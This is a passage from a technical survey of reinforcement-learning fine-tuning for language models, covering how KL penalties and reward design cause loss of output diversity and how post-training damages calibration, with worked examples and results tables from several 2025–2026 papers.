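*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer in a sampled group a share proportional to its current probability divided by its probability when sampled. The target shares are proportional to exp(r(x)/τ), where τ sets how sharply they favour high rewards. All the shares are equal just after sampling, and the paper proves that the usual group-based update is then exactly a gradient descent step on the reverse KL to a target of this kind. When one answer in four is correct, GRPO's scaling of rewards implies a target that gives that answer about three quarters of the total.

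Once the target is explicit, a developer can minimise forward KL to it instead. Qu and colleagues report higher success rates with this method than with ordinary updates toward the same targets, both in one attempt and in several. They tested models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry tasks. Two correct answers receive equal target shares, so a perfect update keeps their current relative probabilities. With a yes-or-no reward, an unlimited series of perfect updates would converge to the conditioned target. But each update uses only the latest model as its reference, so nothing pulls the model back toward the base if errors accumulate.

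Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, instead add a matching term to GRPO. Their method, DMPO, samples eight answers and gives answer i the target share

exp(r_i/T) / Σ exp(r_j/T)

The model's share has the same form, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of r_i/T. The added loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of shares. Li and colleagues present this loss as an approximation to forward KL, whose gradient can become very large when the model assigns almost no probability to an answer.

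They tested DMPO mainly on ten kinds of hard optimisation problem, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. These problems have many valid answers, but good ones are rare. An answer's score is its quality relative to a conventional solver's answer, or zero if invalid. The mathematics and visual reasoning rows of the table show accuracy instead.

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
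| Optimisation problems in images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| The same, with 16 attempts | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Six mathematics tests | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Seven visual reasoning tests | 36.8% | 37.1% |

DMPO's advantage with 16 attempts suggests that its attempts found better answers instead of repeating the same one. The improvement depends on both the GRPO part and the matching term. When the researchers trained on the matching term alone, the score on problems in images was 38.5%, about the same as GRPO's.

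DMPO also isn't designed to preserve the base model's distribution. Its target depends only on reward, so two tours with equal reward have equal probability under it, even if the base model generates one a thousand times as often as the other.

The researchers set T to 1/15, so a quality difference of 0.1 changes the target's exponent by 1.5. Because DMPO uses the average log-probability per token, matching the target requires that average to differ by 1.5 too. For two answers of 400 tokens each, the total difference is 600 nats, so a perfect match would put practically all the probability on the better answer. This may help explain why DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, a difference Li and colleagues attribute to more confident reasoning.

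Other direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have given conflicting results. *DyJR* (2026) tests a method that replays earlier successful answers, and reports an average score of 32.5 with forward KL and 29.4 with reverse KL. The method's default, based on the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, scored 34.1. That score fell to 31.7 when the reference distribution stayed fixed instead of following recent answers, so the choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL was the better penalty when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the entropy higher than was useful.

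### Proofs that the base model never writes

The conditioned target can't contain a proof that has zero probability under the base model, and a very rare proof can become common only if training finds it. If all four attempts at a theorem fail, they get the same pseudo-reward, so subtracting the average leaves no training signal. Each theorem gets about ten attempts over the whole run, so one that the base model proves once in a million attempts would almost certainly never contribute to training.

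A model can still improve on such theorems by learning from easier ones. The base model had failed in 256 attempts to prove any of the seven theorems that α = 0.25 added, and none of them was in the training set. Kruszewski and colleagues nevertheless think this kind of training reweights what the base model can already do. For one theorem they examined closely, the base model already gave high probability to the proofs from every fine-tuned model they checked.

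## Language and chemistry models: why diversity falls under a KL penalty

Kruszewski and colleagues attributed the lost variety of Lean proofs to the direction of the KL divergence, but their experiments did not rule out other causes. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the target distribution, which is what a model would learn if training with a KL penalty succeeded perfectly. They concluded that with common settings, outputs from this distribution would often have little variety.

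### What perfect training would produce

Perfect training leads to the tilted target, p0(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Dividing the target probability of one output, x, by that of another, y, cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

log[p*(x)/p*(y)] = log[p0(x)/p0(y)] + [r(x) − r(y)]/β

Suppose the base model writes replies x and y equally often, but x has a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, perfect training makes x e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as probable as y. A learned reward model gives almost every reply a slightly different score, so practically all the probability would go to the top-scoring reply, even though a gap of 0.1 may be only an error in that model. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus has the same problem, because the target distribution still contains an exponential of the reward.

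If two outputs have equal rewards, as two correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, so lowering β doesn't make the rarer one more likely relative to the other.

When a common output is good and a rarer one is better, β decides which of them is more probable. They are equally probable when

β = [r(rare) − r(common)] / [log p0(common) − log p0(rare)]

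GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with 100 possible outputs. The common good output has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally probable at the critical value of β, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the common output was more probable at β = 0.15 and the better one at β = 0.10. By the formula, the better output is about ten times as probable at β = 0.06, and the common one has almost no probability at β = 0.001.

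### Does the direction of the KL matter?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL divergence doesn't explain collapse in a flexible model. In their simulation, a model with an adjustable probability for every output matched both peaks of a two-peaked distribution, whether it minimised forward or reverse KL. The usual intuition that direction matters comes from fitting a simpler curve, such as a bell curve, to two separate peaks. Minimising reverse KL then places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. If large neural networks are as flexible as the simulated model, whether they collapse depends only on the target distribution.

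Penalising forward KL from the base model instead of reverse KL gives a different target:

p*(x) = β p0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

Here Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep the ratio of their base model probabilities. Reward gaps have a much weaker effect, but the target distribution can still be concentrated on a few outputs. For example, a model might have only two possible outputs, equally probable in the base model, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. At β = 0.001, the output with the higher reward becomes 200 times as probable as the other.

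The argument shows that a narrow target is enough to cause collapse, even without reverse KL. The direction of the KL may still matter if real language models aren't flexible enough to fit the target. After Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on exact samples of texts containing "amazing", the model still left the word out 44% of the time.

### Evening out the good outputs

To get more variety, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the target itself is more varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every output in a batch whose reward reaches a threshold. The one with the highest base probability becomes the anchor, z. Each good output x then receives the reward

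r(z) + β log[p0(z)/p0(x)]

The rarer an output is in the base model, the larger its bonus. Substituting this reward into the formula for the tilted target gives every good output the same target probability, p0(z) exp(r(z)/β)/Z. In the two-token example at β = 0.1, the anchor AB keeps its reward of 1, while BB's reward rises to 1.07. This small change moves the target from a 2:1 ratio to an even split.

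Preserving the learned distribution requires keeping the base ratio unchanged, which GX-Chen and colleagues count as a defect, so MARA increases variety by departing from the base distribution. Its even split is close to the conditioned target when the base ratio is 2:1, but would be 1.61 nats away in reverse KL if the ratio were 99:1.

Whether that is a loss depends on what the base proportions represent. When a model has to pick 1 or 2 at random, its preference for 1 is an error. In translation, a low base probability often means that a phrase is awkward, and the reward may not reflect that. An even distribution over all texts above a reward threshold would also be strange, because long, odd texts vastly outnumber short, natural ones. If even a small share of them passed the threshold, they would take most of the probability. In practice, MARA adjusts only the rewards of outputs the model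 has already sampled, which probably prevents this.

### MARA on numbers, chat and molecules

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often, and MARA matched ordinary training on correctness.

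The target distribution can't fully explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. The numbers 1 and 2 earned the same reward, so perfect training would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the base model, but the rest settled on 2, which is always less likely than 1 under the target.

The next test used a learned reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests. The highest-scoring replies in each batch counted as good. After training, the model generated ten replies to each test prompt.

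| Model | Score from a second reward model | Variety of phrases | Variety in meaning | Distinct replies out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA had the best scores on the second reward model and the most varied phrasing. The number of distinct replies has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out, and only slightly. Variety in meaning fell in every trained model, including both versions of MARA.

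The chemistry test added MARA to REINVENT, a widely used reinforcement learning method for designing molecules. The reward combined how well a molecule is predicted to bind to a certain protein, how drug-like it is, and whether a program could find a way to make it. With 10,000 reward evaluations per run, REINVENT alone found an average of 6,569 different molecules with a reward above 0.80, and REINVENT with MARA found 6,834. Above 0.85, the averages were 1,614 and 1,796.

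MARA also found slightly more molecules in a harder version that allowed only one type of chemical reaction. But most of these gains were about as large as the variation between runs. When the researchers doubled the weight on the reward, MARA found fewer molecules than REINVENT in three of four comparisons. Both methods produced about the same variety of molecular structures.

### Noise that accumulates

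Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, trace the loss of variety to random errors in training. They begin with an ideal update, which maximizes the expected reward for a given penalty on moving away from the current model. They prove that, with a yes-or-no reward, this update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the distribution among correct answers stays the same.

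Real updates use a small sample of answers, so they are noisy. Suppose a model answers a question with heads or tails, each with probability 0.5, and both are correct. A noisy update moves the probability of heads to 0.4 or 0.6 at random. The average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. After another step of the same size, the average entropy is 0.652, because a step away from 0.5 lowers the entropy more than a step back raises it.

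Sampling errors accumulate because each round of samples comes from the latest model. If the share of heads rises to 0.6 by chance, the next round starts from 0.6, and without a KL penalty nothing pulls it back to 0.5. The penalty pulls the model toward the base ratio, but with a small β the pull may be too weak to overcome the noise. This could explain how a model collapses even when the penalty's target distribution is diverse.

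The theorem requires entropy to curve downward as a function of the model's parameters along every possible update. For a coin whose only parameter is the log-odds of heads, this holds only while the probability of heads is between about 18% and 82%. The theorem is therefore a better description of how variety starts to fall than of how it disappears.

To isolate the noise, Huang and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to school mathematics problems and gave every answer a reward of 1. The average update is then zero, yet entropy fell over the long run. They also tried a reward of −1 for every answer. This usually raises entropy, because it mostly suppresses common answers. But when a rare answer comes up, it becomes rarer still. The theory predicts infrequent but large drops in entropy, which the researchers observed.

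Subtracting a group's average reward, as GRPO does, makes the updates less noisy. Huang and colleagues found that with this subtraction, entropy fell less during reinforcement learning and the model eventually reached a similar training reward.

### Penalising drift among correct answers only

A fall in entropy doesn't always mean that correct answers have become less varied. If A is the share of correct answers, a model's entropy is

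H = h(A) + A·H(correct) + (1 − A)·H(wrong)

where h(A) is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.693 nats. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the figures are 300 and 100 nats. Raising accuracy from 30% to 80% then lowers the total from about 240 to 140 nats, even if neither group changes at all.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows that the KL divergence from the base model splits in a similar way. One part comes from the change in the success rate and is unavoidable if that rate changes. The others measure how the relative probabilities of answers have changed among correct answers and among wrong ones. An ordinary KL penalty applies to all of these parts, so it discourages higher accuracy as well as lost variety.

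Huang and colleagues penalise only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers. Their conditional KL penalty is β·KL(π′‖p*), where π′ is the fine-tuned model's distribution after removing wrong answers and p* is the conditioned target. The algorithm calculates log(π/p0) for each correct answer in a sampled group, subtracts the average over the group's correct answers, and deducts β times the result from the reward.

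Suppose the model writes one correct proof 20 times as often as the base model did and another half as often. At β = 0.1, their rewards become 0.82 and 1.18, so training favours the proof that has become rarer. If both proofs had become three times as common, the method would penalise neither. It needs at least two correct answers in a group, and it does not change the rewards of wrong ones.

With this penalty, the conditioned target is the optimum at every positive β, because it has the maximum reward and zero penalty. In theory, a developer therefore no longer has to weaken the penalty that protects diversity to get a high success rate, as long as the model is flexible enough to match the target.

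Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward, while a conditional penalty allowed higher rewards and kept correct answers varied. Over 20 passes through the data, a conditional penalty with β = 1 preserved the distribution among correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with β = 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy.

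The model trained without a penalty did well on tests similar to the training problems but collapsed on much harder ones. The conditional penalty did better on both kinds of test than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. It still didn't preserve the distribution perfectly, because the model uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update for one changes the others.

### Training on a model's own samples

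Although reinforcement learning can reduce variety, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that it damaged the base model's other abilities less than supervised training did. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated tasks such as common-sense reasoning and coding. At the same performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less, even without a KL penalty.

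Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(p0‖π), measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network. The image network classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so many different distributions were perfect solutions. When the team calculated the one closest to the base model and used it for supervised training, the resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

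An experiment on the science questions compared four methods to find out why reinforcement learning stays closer to the base model. Two methods trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from elsewhere, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the base model for the same gain. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the effect to training on the model's own samples, and found that supervised training can forget much less if the model generates new samples for each pass through the data.

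Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, which already have a reasonable probability, and the reward only changes how much weight each one gets. A correct answer from another source may be extremely improbable under the base model, and training on it then moves the model far from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. This solution is the conditioned target when the model can represent it.

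Variety can still fall in practice. In the two-token example, a model that always writes AB is only about 0.4 nats farther from the base than the conditioned target is. A model trained on unfamiliar human answers could easily be tens of nats away from the base.

### Larger updates for common answers

The theorems of Huang and Shenfeld describe updates that change probabilities directly. Ordinary training changes parameters, and this can favour common answers even without noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model with a separate score for each outcome. If pᵢ is an outcome's probability and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, gradient ascent on expected reward gives

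d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

In the two-token example, the equation predicts that training to maximise reward alone raises the ratio of AB to BB from 2:1 to about 37:1 by the time 99% of outputs end in B. Under the ideal update of Huang and colleagues, the ratio would stay at 2:1.

A language model has no separate score for each output, so neither calculation describes it exactly. Sinha and colleagues also say that the divergence occurs regardless of a KL penalty. That claim is too strong, because the optimum of the penalised objective is still the tilted target, where AB and BB have their base ratio. Training reaches this optimum only if the penalty is strong enough.

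Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. If six of eight samples are AB and two are BB, each with a reward of 1, the rewards become 1/0.75 = 1.33 for AB and 1/0.25 = 4 for BB. The stable solution gives each outcome a probability proportional to its original reward, so, like MARA, it makes equally good outcomes equally likely and discards the base model's proportions.

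Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles in which a language model has to find as many explanations of some data as possible. The table shows the share of all valid explanations found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for DNA | 9.5% | 60.7% |

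These gains are large, but the results on molecules are harder to interpret. In a version of GX-Chen and colleagues' harder chemistry task, the new method found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found about one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments, however, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100 such molecules. The set-ups probably differed, and the weak baseline may account for much of the improvement.

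The method also depends on recognising when two outputs have the same outcome. Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so if every text counts as a separate outcome, each has the same share of the group and the scaling changes nothing.

### Telling the explanations apart

If researchers trained many copies of a model on a problem with several equally rewarded answers, changing only the random seed, the results would differ depending on which of the proposed causes was at work.

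| Cause | Equally rewarded answers across runs | Effect of much larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow target | Base ratio kept in every run | None |
| Accumulated noise | Different runs lose different answers, with roughly the base ratio on average | Less variety lost |
| Larger updates for common answers | The most common answer gains in every run | Little |
| Reverse KL in an inflexible model | Rare answers lost, unless training minimises forward KL to the same target | Little |

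Replacing a learned score with a pass or fail would also test whether the target is narrow, since it removes the small reward gaps that a low β magnifies. If variety still falls, the cause must be something else, as in the task of writing 1 or 2. In that task, the runs that settled on 2 suggest noise, but most runs settled on 1, which would fit either noise or larger updates for common answers. Knowing the base model's exact ratio of 1s to 2s and doing more runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

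The clearest evidence that noise reduces diversity comes from a simpler setting. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Without a KL penalty, its paths kept becoming less varied after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, until it produced only one path for each pair of points. At 100% accuracy, every path it wrote had the same reward, so neither reward gaps nor larger average updates for common paths could explain the continued fall. With a KL penalty, the paths stayed varied, but training accuracy was lower.

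GRPO would not have this source of noise when every answer in a group is correct, because subtracting the average leaves no reward to learn from. Its risk to variety is therefore greatest on problems that the model still sometimes gets wrong.

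## Question answering: calibration before and after post-training

Asking a model the same question many times shows how confident it is. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the model gives Paris a probability of about 70%. Post-training for a helpful or polite style often makes models far more confident but only slightly more accurate, even though there is no obvious reason for a change in style to affect these probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues tested dozens of models with and without post-training and proposed an explanation for the difference.

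### Measuring confidence in an answer's meaning

A next-token probability gives the model's confidence only if one token determines the answer, as in a multiple-choice question. With open questions, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different sequences with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and grouped the answers by meaning. For trivia and factual questions, a second language model shortened long answers and judged which matched. For most mathematics answers, a program could extract and compare the results.

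The model's confidence on a question is the share of its answers that fall in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers. This definition covers only the most common answer. According to the paper, it would be too much to expect ordinary training to calibrate the probabilities of all possible answers at once.

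### Why predicting tokens can calibrate whole answers

Miscalibration leaves an easy reduction in training loss. Correcting a confidence of 70% to an actual accuracy of 60%, for example, lowers the average loss per question by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues considered adjustments that raise or lower the probability of a model's most common answer by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. They proved that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

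A model that writes one token at a time has to spread this adjustment over its tokens. Let g(prefix) be the probability that an answer with this beginning will have the most common meaning once complete. The adjusted probability of each token is then proportional to

p(token | prefix) · [1 + (c − 1) · g(prefix + token)]

where c is the factor by which the odds of the most common answer should change. Going from 70% to 60% requires c = 0.643. Suppose every answer begins with "Paris", "Rome" or "It's", and 70% of those that begin with "It's" name Paris. The bracket is then 0.643 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0.75 for "It's". To get these factors right, the model must know before its first token how likely each opening is to lead to Paris. This is the look-ahead factor h from exact conditioning, with "means Paris" as the property.

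The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can foresee the distribution of its own answers, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France, but hard when it requires a long calculation, because the model reaches its result only by working through the steps. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the prediction applies to it too. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) have other objectives, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them.

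Only the equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof. Nakkiran and colleagues support the rest of the argument with partial proofs and an experiment on school mathematics. They added a few trainable parameters to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained each to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the original model's final answers. Where this worked well, the original model was usually well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned step by step and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

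### Base models, instruct models and reasoning

The main tests covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They included both base models and instruct models, which developers release after post-training for chat. The questions came from four collections: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions that are hard for earlier GPT models (SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. These combinations made more than 650 tests.

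| Model | Direct answers | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Instruct | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on competition mathematics |

On competition mathematics, for example, the Qwen3-14B base model had a calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.03 or less for both kinds of direct answer. The base model with reasoning and the instruct model in all three styles had errors between 0.15 and 0.95, where 0.95 means almost complete confidence in answers that are almost always wrong.

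Size made little difference to the calibration of the base models' direct answers, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, by contrast, had found that larger base models were better calibrated.

The base Mistral-7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning on conversations were both better calibrated than a third version, which had the same fine-tuning followed by DPO and was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, but the DPO stage used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

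Reasoning worsened calibration even without post-training. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in different ways, the model's most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 60%. When most problems follow this pattern, answers given with 60% confidence are right nearly 100% of the time.

### Multiple-choice questions, from GPT-4 to 2026

Researchers already knew from multiple-choice questions that post-training can damage calibration. On these questions, the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D directly give its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) described the damage, and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) then showed that a well-calibrated base model became much less calibrated after post-training.

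Developers now rarely publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Outside researchers can make this comparison for open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It tests each instruct model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format, which marks each piece of text as the user's or the model's. The table shows the calibration error, with accuracy in brackets.

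| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% (63%) | 11.8% (69%) | 16.7% (69%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7% (74%) | 8.0% (79%) | 10.9% (79%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% (68%) | 24.0% (70%) | 24.2% (73%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0% (81%) | 11.3% (82%) | 13.7% (83%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2% (49%) | 38.4% (57%) | 42.1% (58%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3% (73%) | 22.3% (74%) | 24.5% (74%) |

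Post-training raised the average calibration error from 6.2% to 19.3%, and the chat format raised it further to 22.0%. Average accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points over both steps.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that the chat format raised models' confidence in any answer presented as their own. To test this, they placed each of the four options in either the model's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the option appeared in the model's turn. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

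A user can get a more reliable confidence estimate by presenting the model's answer as someone else's. Even with this reframing, the model's confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, so the estimate is still too high. Reframing also doesn't change the probabilities of the answers themselves.

### Why a KL penalty doesn't protect calibration

A KL penalty holds the fine-tuned model near its starting point, and it also protects calibration if the reward depends only on style. In that case, the tilted target keeps the relative probabilities of different answers in the same style. A reward that also depends on the answer changes those probabilities.

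Take a set of questions on which a base model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and suppose the likelier answer is right on 70% of them. A reward model gives the likelier answer 0.1 more, perhaps because it sounds more familiar. At β = 0.05, the tilted target multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/0.05) = 7.39, and its new probability is

0.7 × 7.39 / (0.7 × 7.39 + 0.3) = 0.945

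The model's confidence rises to 94.5%, but its accuracy stays at 70% because its most common answer doesn't change. The divergence from the base model is only 0.19 nats, while Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 nats. The pretraining loss would have penalized the change, because it rises from 0.61 to 0.91 nats per question if the right answer is always one of the two.

Even a perfectly accurate reward would cause overconfidence here. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model can't identify which of these questions are the exceptions. The likelier answer then earns 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. Given this gap of 0.4, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 is to give the likelier answer 99.99% of the time. This increases the average reward, since a single sampled answer is now right 70% of the time instead of 58%, and the reward doesn't penalize certainty.

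Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derived the same effect for rewards learned from human preferences. In the standard model of preferences, the reward gap between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If 80% of people prefer the first reply, the odds are 4 to 1. Dividing the gap by β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, which is about a million to one. If the original model wrote both replies equally often, the optimal model writes the first 99.9999% of the time. DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so the effect also applies to the DPO version of Mistral-7B.

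### Raising the temperature

Kadavath and colleagues found that a higher sampling temperature corrected much of the post-training miscalibration on multiple-choice questions. A temperature of T divides the log-odds between two answers by T. If post-training had multiplied all log-odds by the same number, setting T to that number would undo the change exactly.

A constant reward gap adds to the log-odds instead, so no single temperature corrects the confidence on every question. In the example, T = 3.36 brings the confidence back from 94.5% to 70%. On a question where the base model's confidence was 90%, the same reward gap and temperature give 78%.

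Raising the temperature also works only for short answers. In a long text, it makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and one bad token can make the rest incoherent. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which a DPO model, sampled at a temperature of 1.4, writes a two-sentence story that breaks down into fragments of code and invented words.

Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, applies a kind of temperature to whole texts during training. It uses the fact that the KL penalty is a difference between two quantities:

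KL(π‖p0) = H(π, p0) − H(π)

H(π, p0) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p0 over the fine-tuned model's outputs, and it discourages outputs that the original model finds unlikely. H(π) is the entropy, which rewards variety. An ordinary KL penalty gives both the same weight. Slocum and colleagues give them separate weights, β for the cross-entropy and α for the entropy:

E[r(x)] + α H(π) − β H(π, p0)

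The optimum is proportional to p0(x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x)/α). This is the usual tilted target with each text's probability raised to the power β/α, so α/β acts as a temperature on whole texts. In the example, doubling α to 0.1 lowers the confidence from 94.5% to 81%.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. They took a Mistral-7B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning and trained it on human preferences. Ordinary DPO made its calibration significantly worse. With a higher α, the trained models soon became better calibrated than the starting model, with about the same accuracy as DPO.

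The method does not fully preserve the original model's distribution. If two texts have equal rewards and the original model wrote one twice as often as the other, a whole-text temperature of 2 reduces that ratio to 1.41. The paper also guarantees calibration at α = 1 only with respect to the raters' preferences, adjusted for the original model's probabilities. If 80% of raters prefer a popular misconception, a model that matches their preferences will be confidently wrong.

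### Training on the right answers

If DPO damages calibration because it drops the prediction loss, training on that loss again should help. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct letter as the target, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. The table shows the calibration error of each model's top answer on 2,000 other questions from the same collections.

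| Model | After preference training | Temperature adjusted | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% |

Fine-tuning on the answers also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before in comparisons of their chat replies.

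The advantage over a simple temperature adjustment is less clear than the table suggests. When Xiao and colleagues measured the error across all four options instead of only the top one, the temperature adjustment gave a lower error on all four models. On science questions not covered in training, it also gave a lower error for the top answer with Vicuna and, by a small margin, with Llama.

The last column comes from a version that learned to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. This raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the same kinds of question but made the models overconfident again, so Xiao and colleagues added a second loss term. They grouped the training questions by the model's confidence, measured the accuracy in each group, and trained the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. When they trained on this term alone, the model guessed at random,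 with a calibration error close to zero and an accuracy of 25%.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues (2025) train a model to state a confidence with each answer, and add a term based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of s has an average Brier score of

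0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s²

This penalty is smallest at s = 0.7, where it is 0.21, and is 0.27 at s = 0.945. But a model trained with this reward can state its confidence accurately even if its distribution of answers has collapsed. For example, it could write "Paris" in all 50 answers and still correctly state 70% each time.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the reward to the answers instead. The method samples eight answers to a question and gives each correct one a reward of 1. It then adds a bonus to each answer, with a weight that grows from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The bonus is the share of the other seven answers that agree with it if it is correct, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

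Suppose five answers are "Paris", which is correct, and three are "Rome". With a weight of 1, each "Paris" earns 1 + 4/7 = 1.57 and each "Rome" earns 5/7 = 0.71. If the three wrong answers had named different cities, each of them would have earned 1. The model therefore learns to repeat correct answers and vary its wrong ones, so agreement among answers indicates correctness.

Three instruct models were trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and tested on new HotpotQA questions and three other collections. The table shows the average calibration error.

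| Model | Before | Correctness reward only | Stated-confidence reward | Semantic reward |
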